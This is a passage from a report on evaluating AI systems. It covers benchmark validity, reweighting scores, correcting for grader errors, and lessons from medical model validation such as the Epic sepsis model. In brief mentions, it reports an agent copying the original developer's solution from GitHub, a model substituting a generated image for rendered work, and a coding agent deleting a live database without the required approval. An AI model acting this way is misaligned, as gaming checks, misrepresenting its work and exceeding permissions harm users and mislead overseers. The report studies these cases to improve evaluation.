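The maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that had once been accepted, so METR divides each merge rate by 68%. A rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. This reduces the gap to 24 points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch by mistake as a good human one. Even after this adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

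Many rejections were about code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, but some patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem. The mismatch can affect rankings too. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 practically tied on the automatic tests, passing them on 61 and 63 of the 95 items, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current systems. It is also unclear whether the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR included only models that had been the best at their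 release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The model's patches passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, four of which had passed, and judged that none could be merged as is. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a task. A metric that counts only patches that can be merged as is would give such a patch no credit, though a developer might find it a useful starting point.

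In several runs, the agent found the original developer's solution on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, but an evaluator who looked only at the test results would have counted them as successes.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches across 27 items and found only one item where the tests had rejected a valid patch. On these projects, the tests were mostly too lenient.

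In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that leaked items and faulty test design limit how well SWE-bench Verified measures the best models (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). Epoch AI labels the benchmark "flawed". In a batch of eight benchmark reviews, Epoch verified one benchmark, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

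### Tests built from paid work

Some newer tests are based on work that people are paid to do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of them.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Source | Experts in 44 occupations wrote them | Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote them | Freelancers supplied past projects |
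| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a human's | A language model checks a list of facts | Experts compare the AI's work with a human's |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In the same month, the best systems matched or beat professionals on 74% of one set of tasks and 4% of another. Neither set is a random sample of paid work, so neither figure measures the share of paid work that AI could do.

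OpenAI's GDPval comes closest to starting from a list. It covers the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and, within them, occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. But experts wrote the 30 tasks for each occupation instead of drawing them from real records, and an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with many. About 5% of the tasks treat a past period as the future. One task is to analyze the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier for a system that can look up what happened.

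The Remote Labor Index's strength is that its projects are real commissions, worth over $140,000 in total according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. However, it includes only projects whose results a person could judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of animation, 3D design and audio.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. When the test came out in 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), citing Anthropic's comparisons, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. A score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. If the 240 were a random sample of similar projects,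 the 95% interval would be about 35% to 47%.

Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better test conditions. At first, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The later conditions are probably closer to how a serious user would set up a system, so the early scores likely understated how well agents would perform in practice.

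The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The Center had tuned this agent to match human verdicts on earlier models.

| | Human judges | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could track relative progress. It was much less useful for estimating how many projects a client would accept. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering the picture from its crude 3D model. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, and AI judges also lack the skill to do that.

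Human working time was a poor guide to how difficult these projects were for the systems, since success rates didn't fall as the projects got longer. The systems still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some coding projects in minutes that would take people hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be applied to freelance work in general.

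All three tests give the system fixed instructions and accept a single delivery, whereas real clients change their minds and answer questions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that whole jobs disappear.

### Comparing scores with real work

An organisation can also test systems on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short of Epoch's standard.

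The 65% is the share of the grading criteria that a system met, not the share of tasks it finished, and an article that meets two thirds of the criteria may be unpublishable. With only 11 tasks, the standard error could be as high as 14 points. The test does have a clear target population, though, and it includes the work of finding context, which most benchmarks leave out.

In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified items on their own. METR thinks this result is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is better evidence about the benchmark than about current systems.

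Lin and colleagues show why records from everyday use often don't solve the problem of representativeness. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, when the automated system stops driving. Companies chose their own routes and conditions, so a low rate could reflect a good system or easy roads. Companies with more cars on the road tend to report more crashes, and federal crash reports don't include the miles driven needed to adjust for this. One study related Waymo's crashes to 7.14 million miles of driving, but its comparison with human drivers still depends on matching the places and road types.

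An office assistant's logs have a similar weakness. They contain only the tasks people chose to give it, and people soon stop giving it tasks it fails at.

### When an unrepresentative test is better

Hard items are often the best way to compare strong systems. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an item separates systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability.

Suppose two models always succeed on the same 95% of a company's tasks. On the hard 5%, one succeeds 40% of the time and the other 60%, so their overall success rates are 97% and 98%. If both models take the same test, about 50 hard tasks are enough for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. A random sample of the company's work would need about 1,000 tasks, because only one in 20 is hard enough to show a difference between the models.

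The hard test identifies the better model, but its 20-point gap is 20 times the difference the company would notice. It also doesn't measure whether both models handle the easy tasks perfectly, as assumed here. If the stronger model failed on 2% of them, it would be the worse choice.

A test of the limits of a system's ability doesn't need to mirror average use. If the question is whether a system can help someone break into a network, the relevant tasks are the ones an attacker would choose, even if those tasks are rare in ordinary use. One reproducible success shows that the system can do a task, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't unless the testers tried hard to get it to succeed.

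| Kind of test | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hard items that a program can grade | One system is better than another at this kind of problem | The system can do a given share of a job |
| Search for the limits of ability | The system can do this under these conditions | It will do this at a given rate in ordinary use |
| Selected projects from paid work | The system matches professionals on a given share of these projects | It can replace people in an occupation |
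| Random sample of one organisation's tasks | The system succeeds at about this rate on that organisation's work | It will do as well elsewhere |
| Records from use | These failures happen, and at this rate if the number of attempts is known | One system is better than another that had different tasks |

Only a random sample of a buyer's own tasks directly estimates how well a system will do for that buyer, and the sample needn't be large. With 100 independent tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points. The buyer should draw the tasks from a complete list before seeing how any system does on them, and should keep the messy ones. The people who normally accept or reject such work should grade the results. A claim about other organisations would need a test on their tasks too.

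## Can a score be corrected for unrepresentative items and imperfect grading?

An evaluator who can't draw a new sample of real tasks can sometimes correct an existing score. To do this, the evaluator must know something about how the test differs from real tasks, or about how often the grader is wrong, and must assume that everything else stays the same.

### Reweighting by type of task

Suppose a test has 400 short tasks, of which a system solves 90%, and 100 long tasks, of which it solves 40%. The system's score is 80%. If a company's work is 30% short tasks and 70% long ones, the corrected score is

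0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55%.

This is the same as giving each item a weight equal to its type's share of the work divided by its share of the test. A short task gets 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, and a long one gets 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. The result now depends mostly on the 100 long tasks, so it is less precise than a score from 500 items should be. A formula that *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) traces to Kish (1965) measures the loss:

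effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 500²/1,281 ≈ 195.

The corrected score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error would have been 2.0 points if the evaluator had built the test from 150 short and 350 long tasks. Large weights reduce precision disproportionately. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), which is about surveys, points out that doubling a group's weight quadruples its contribution to the loss of precision.

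Reweighting test items often reduces the effective sample size only modestly. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweights items to compare the calibration of language models fairly, and the median effective sample size across 120 comparisons was 90% of the actual number of items. In the worst case it was 14%, which is a good reason to report the effective sample size every time.

The types can be difficulty levels as well as topics or lengths. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles, but the rewriting failed more often on hard questions, which left too many easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels, based on how well several models did on them, and weighted each level by its share of the original benchmark.

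An evaluator must also decide what unit to measure the shares in, such as tasks or hours. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. The spans represent gaps in what a model knows, and users run into the wide gaps more often than a count of gaps suggests. If the company's short tasks take 15 minutes and its long ones take four hours, long tasks make up 97% of the hours, and weighting by hours instead of by number of tasks lowers the score from 55% to 41%.

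### When tasks of the same type differ

Reweighting assumes that the system's success rate within each type of task is the same in the test as in use. The 55% is right only if the company's long tasks are about as hard as the test's. If the system would solve only 20% of the company's long tasks, the true figure is 41%. Reweighting can also make the estimate less accurate. If employees supervise long tasks closely and get 80% of them solved, the true figure is 83%, which is much closer to the uncorrected 80% than to the corrected 55%.

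A single label can hide such differences. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of legal work, where a study may sample routine files while the claim it is meant to support also covers novel, urgent or multilingual ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a model that relies on an outdated record of users' activity. Weighting by type of user corrects for a change in who the users are, but not for a change in how active similar users appear to be.

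*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) discusses the same problem in medicine, where researchers want to apply a drug trial's result to patients unlike those in the trial. They can check from the data whether the trial included every kind of patient, but not whether similar patients inside and outside the trial would respond alike, so they try to measure the characteristics most likely to matter. Evaluators of AI systems are often better off because they can usually run the system on 30 of the company's own long tasks, which would expose a large discrepancy.

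The shares may be uncertain too. If long tasks make up between 50% and 80% of the work, the corrected score is between 50% and 65%, and the evaluator can report that range. For an open-ended chatbot, even a range may be hard to defend. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that writing down a probability distribution over users' requests doesn't establish that future requests will follow it.

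### Uses with no test items

Weighting cannot correct for a type of task that the test leaves out, but the evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible overall success rates. Suppose 10% of the work is of an untested type and the system's corrected score on the other 90% is 55%. Its overall success rate is then between 49.5% (0.9 × 55%), if it fails every untested task, and 59.5%, if it solves them all.

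Allowing for sampling error in the 55% widens this range to roughly 43% to 66%. The range narrows if everyone agrees that the untested tasks are at least as hard as the long ones. The system should then solve no more than 40% of the untested tasks, which lowers the upper limit, before sampling error, from 59.5% to 53.5%.

Untested tasks add more uncertainty to a comparison between two systems than to a single system's score. If untested tasks make up 10% of the work, and one system scores 55% on the rest while another scores 50%, the tested tasks give the first system a 4.5-point lead overall. The untested tasks could move that difference by up to 10 points in either direction. Testing a small number of the missing tasks greatly reduces this uncertainty. With 20 independent tasks of the missing type, the standard error they add to each system's overall score is at most 1.1 points.

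If the evaluator can't get those items, the honest course is to report the result only as performance on the test. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, follows this rule. When the test cases overlap too little with the intended use, or the weights are too unstable, it reports the unweighted result separately and doesn't describe it as performance in the intended use.

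### When positive cases are rarer in use

If positive cases are rarer in use than in the test, a detector's probabilities will be too high. The evaluator can correct them by converting them to odds:

corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of a positive case in use / odds of a positive case in the test).

Suppose a flaw detector is calibrated on a test where half the functions have a flaw, but only 5% of functions in the company's code do. The odds of a flaw are 1 to 1 in the test and 1 to 19 in the company's code, so the odds of a flaw at every rating fall by a factor of 19.

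| Rating on the balanced test | Corrected probability when 5% have a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

The software team with a cost ratio of 0.05 should open only functions that the detector rates at 0.50 or higher. If the team applied a 0.05 cut-off to the uncorrected ratings, it would open functions with a 0.3% chance of a flaw.

This correction assumes that only the mix of flawed and sound functions changes, while each kind looks the same everywhere. The assumption is plausible when the condition causes what the detector sees, as a disease causes symptoms. It fails if the test's flaws were planted and are easier to spot than real ones. It also makes no sense for weather forecasts, as Flores and colleagues explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain, not the reverse. The conditions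 that justify a 70% forecast may arise less often in a drier region, but when they do, the forecast should still be 70%.

### Averaging over a range of prevalences

Evaluators may know only roughly how common a condition will be where the system is used. For such cases, Flores and colleagues propose a score that holds the cost ratio c fixed and averages net benefit over prevalences between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. It resembles the bounded scores for uncertain costs, but the range covers prevalences instead of costs.

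They spread the weight evenly over the log-odds of the prevalence, because prevalence can differ between places by a factor of ten or more. If the prevalence ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 100, this puts about half of the weight below one in 1,000. Spreading the weight evenly over the prevalence itself would put only about a tenth there.

The average loss, in units of one found flaw, can be calculated item by item:

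1. Find the prevalence at which the item's corrected probability would equal c. Call it r. Users who face a higher prevalence should act on the item, and the others should leave it alone.
2. If r is outside the range, move it to the nearest limit.
3. If the item is positive, its loss is ln((1 − a)/(1 − r))/L, where L is the log-odds of b minus the log-odds of a.
4. If the item is negative, its loss is c/(1 − c) × ln(b/r)/L.
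5. Average the losses of the positive items, average those of the negative items, and add the two averages.

For example, let c be 0.05 and the prevalence lie between 1% and 10%, which makes L about 2.4. A function rated at 0.50 on the balanced test has r = 0.05. Its loss is 0.017 if it has a flaw, because users with a prevalence below 5% would miss it, and 0.015 if it doesn't, because users with a prevalence above 5% would open it for nothing. (The formula in the paper has an extra factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.)

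Detectors that give fixed flags can be compared more simply by finding the prevalence at which they tie. Detector X finds more flaws than Y but raises more false alarms. At c = 0.05, the two tie at a prevalence of about 1.2%, and X is better above that. A team that expects a prevalence between 2% and 10% can therefore choose X without computing an average.

Flores and colleagues applied this reasoning to APACHE IV, a score that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Its predictions appeared more accurate for African American patients than for white patients, but the groups had different death rates. When the researchers compared the groups at equal death rates, accuracy was lower for African American patients across the whole range of rates. The score separated survivors from non-survivors better among African American patients but was badly miscalibrated for them.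 The public dataset was too small to establish that the same holds for the full set of patients, so the case is best read as an illustration of how a difference in prevalence can distort a comparison.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Suppose a language-model grader, or "judge", accepts 95% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity). If the true accuracy is θ, the grader will accept a share of

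0.95 × θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ)

of the answers. Solving this for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, an observed accuracy of 70% becomes (0.70 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 66.7%. METR's adjustment of its merge rates is the same correction with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%.

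The direction of the error depends on how accurate the system is. This grader would give a score of 20% to a system that is never right and 95% to one that is always right. The grader overrates systems whose true accuracy is below 80% and underrates those above. It also shrinks every difference in accuracy between systems by a quarter.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader's two error rates. People grade some of the answers to estimate these rates, and the estimates are often the main source of uncertainty. With 1,000 machine-graded answers and 200 others graded by both the machine and people, the corrected 66.7% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Ignoring the grader's errors would give 1.4 points.

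Human grades of the 200 answers alone would have given a standard error of 3.3 points, so the machine grader did not reduce the error in this example. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real machine graders. They tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than human grading alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to lower the variance.

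### When the grader treats systems differently

The formula's error rates describe the grader, so an evaluator might measure them once and reuse them for every system. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the systems differ in accuracy, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the result can be when they don't. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, with Mistral Large as the judge. Positive numbers mean Gemma is ahead.

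| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates, so the shared correction made a wrong result worse, and that result still looked statistically convincing.

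Even the best method here estimated Gemma's lead at three times its true size. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system, and making weaker claims when they are low or clearly differ between systems. Choosing a correction because it gives the preferred result does not solve the problem.

### Combining a few human grades with many machine grades

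*Prediction-powered inference*, the method in the table's last row, doesn't need the grader's error rates. People grade a random sample of the answers, the machine grades all of them, and the evaluator calculates

human average on the sample + λ × (machine average on the rest − machine average on the sample).

Suppose people grade 100 of 1,000 answers and accept 64. The machine accepts 68 of the same 100 and 70% of the other 900, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest. With λ = 1, the estimate is 64% plus the 2-point difference between the machine's two rates, or 66%.

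The number λ sets how much the machine grades count (this λ is unrelated to the penalty for wrong answers). With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human grades. Any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate, however biased the machine grades are, because that bias affects both machine averages equally and cancels out. The best λ depends on how closely human and machine grades agree, and the evaluator can estimate it from the sample.

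Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the machine helps:

effective number of human grades = human grades / (1 − ρ² × share of answers without a human grade),

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 has a ρ² of about 0.6 in this example, so the 100 human grades are worth a little over 200. This is a better use of human grades than the Rogan–Gladen formula, which uses them only to learn about the grader. With 200 human and 1,000 machine-only grades, the standard error would be about 2.4 points instead of 3.4.

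Arawjo's simulations suggest using at least 30 human grades for each system and a machine grader with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human grade about as informative as one and a half would be alone. Below 0.2, the machine grader isn't worth using. The human-graded sample must be random and must not have been used to tune the grader's prompt, because that would make the grader look more accurate than it is.

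Even a grader that agrees closely with people needs the correction. For graders that give marks on a scale, Arawjo found that the risk of a false positive, a "significant" difference that doesn't exist, was highest when agreement was close. When grades contain little random noise, even a small systematic bias can look like a real difference.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses synthetic data, a developer tests whether style rules improve the feedback from an interview-practice program. The true gain is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the rules also make answers shorter. The machine grader gives longer answers higher scores, so it scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. After a person grades 15 answers from each version, the developer can correct the estimate to a gain of 1.43 points without knowing about the grader's bias.

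When two systems are compared on the same items, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their machine scores on each item. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six machine-translation datasets and showed that the share of human grading saved is roughly the square of this correlation. Since the square of a negative correlation is positive, even a metric that tends to prefer the worse translation can save human grading.

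Researchers have recently applied the method to rankings of language models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, used as a judge of chatbot responses, agreed with 68% of human preferences. If votes split evenly and there are no ties, that implies a ρ² of about 0.13, so the method would save only about an eighth of the human votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a method whose intervals remain valid when a ranking site uses earlier votes to choose the next pair of models to compare.

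An evaluator may need to correct for both grading errors and an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The simplest way is to have people grade a random sample of each type of task, correct the score for each type, and then apply the weights. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more complex estimator that corrects for unrepresentative outputs and raters together and can give valid intervals even if the weights are somewhat wrong.

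### Weighting by frequency or by severity

A score weighted by frequency estimates how often a system will succeed, not how much harm its failures will do. Qi and colleagues mention an AI coding agent that deleted a live database with records for more than a thousand users, despite instructions requiring human approval for changes. Such a failure would barely change an average over thousands of routine requests.

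Suppose an office assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, of which 100 could destroy data if they go wrong. An ordinary failure causes one unit of harm and a destructive one causes 1,000.

| | Failure rate, ordinary requests | Failure rate, risky requests | Overall success rate | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System R | 5% | 2% | 95.0% | 2,495 |
| System S | 8% | 0.5% | 92.1% | 1,292 |

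R succeeds more often, but S does about half as much harm. For R, 1% of the requests account for 80% of the harm. The two systems tie when a destructive failure is 198 times as bad as an ordinary one.

Multiplying each type's frequency by the severity of its failures estimates expected harm. Some evaluators instead give dangerous scenarios extra weight without basing it on frequency or severity. Qi and colleagues describe the result as a risk-aware assessment, not an estimate of average performance in use. Such a score may be adequate for deciding what to fix, but evaluators should not report it as a success rate.

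Severity should also be judged by the final outcome. A mistake in a legal draft may waste a few minutes if a lawyer catches it, but lose the client's case if nobody does. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* warns that a ten-point change in benchmark accuracy isn't a ten-point change in defective drafts or in clients' losses. One study might link benchmark scores to defects, and another might measure how many defects lawyers catch. Their results can be combined only if both apply to the same kind of work and lawyers catch defects equally well whichever system wrote the draft.

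As with hard tasks, the evaluator can test the risky type heavily, then use the weights to restore its true share. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about ten risky ones, and R would probably fail none of them. With 1,000 risky requests, R would be expected to fail 20 and S to fail 5.

If the test had no risky items, the bounds on R's success rate would be only one percentage point apart, because risky requests are 1% of the total. But the bounds on its expected harm would be 495 and 100,495.

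## How do medicine, forensic science and other high-stakes fields validate their tests?

Doctors, forensic examiners and weather forecasters had to decide how to score uncertain predictions long before AI evaluators did. Medicine has the most detailed guidance on metrics, and also some well-documented failures.

### Which measures medicine recommends

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as cancer. Lancet Digital Health published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*.

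They apply two criteria. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe the predictions statistically or weigh the consequences of errors correctly, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and F1 meets neither.

| Domain | Measures | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve, AUC over part of the curve |
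| Calibration | 6 | Calibration plot | None |
| Overall fit of the probabilities | 9 | Plot of the risks given to patients with and without the event | Absolute error and one other |
| Classification at a threshold | 11 | None | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and four others |
| Clinical utility | 3 | Net benefit with a decision curve, or expected cost | None |

The Brier score and log loss are acceptable but not essential, and Van Calster and colleagues find them most useful for comparing models. Researchers may report sensitivity and specificity if they give both.

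AUC is on the list only as a measure of discrimination, and no AUC value shows that a model is useful. The calibration plot shows whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, which AUC does not measure.

The case against accuracy is clearest in their example, a model called ADNEX that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% risk, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer found. The model's risks were too low on average, so they recalibrated it. (The published rates imply the counts in the "after" column.)

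| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers above the threshold | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumours above the threshold | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration found 13 more cancers but also produced 105 more false alarms, or about eight per additional cancer. This is just under the limit of nine, so net benefit barely rises. Accuracy drops by ten points because it weights a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally. The gain from recalibration is slightly overstated because the same women were used for recalibration and testing.

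The guidance rates expected calibration error as strictly proper, which is hard to accept because a program that gives every patient the overall cancer rate also gets a perfect score of zero. This doesn't affect the main recommendations, which are to prefer the calibration plot to any single number for calibration.

Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who recommend F1 or the area under the precision-recall curve when an event is rare. They argue that rarity describes the patients and doesn't determine how serious an error is, which depends on the decision. For example, the treatment for a rare disease may be cheap and harmless, or it may be dangerous.

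### The Epic sepsis model

Developers usually test a medical model on patients similar to those whose data they used to build it. *External validation* means testing the finished model on patients from another place, time or setting. The best-known recent case involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment.

Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent test in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the model's AUC was 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan.

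The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters and disputed the study's conclusions.

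A shortage of data therefore doesn't explain the gap. Singh thought Epic's analysis was correct for its own definition of sepsis. That definition relied on billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic's model had learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted.

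The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the timing matters.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

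A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection. The model could apparently detect that suspicion in the records, which raised its score without giving the doctor any new information. Its predictions before the order were little better than chance.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. The new version lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

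The results still differed a lot between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or get far more alerts. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis. The figure was 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but sepsis was over three times as common.

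These figures also exclude 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because the model can't make a reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

A model's measured performance depends on what counts as one prediction, even when the patients are the same. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes, analysing 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in two ways. Taking each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

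The method based on the highest score favours the model. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms are not counted. It also relies on hindsight, because ward staff can't know in advance which eight hours those will be. When Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53.

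A well-tuned model could probably do better than the hourly results. Boston used the standard version, and Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions after local tuning, with a 12-hour window. But a nurse who has to answer the alerts will care more about the 24 false alerts than about the AUC per patient.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can pass external validation and still make patients worse off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to spare them the treatment if they would die soon anyway. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, then stops treating those patients. This harms them,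 because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

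Within six months, 20 patients die because of the model, yet its AUC goes up. Someone who monitored only AUC would call the launch a success. AUC may also fall because a model is helping, for example when doctors give an effective drug to everyone the model rates at high risk of a heart attack and fewer of those patients have one.

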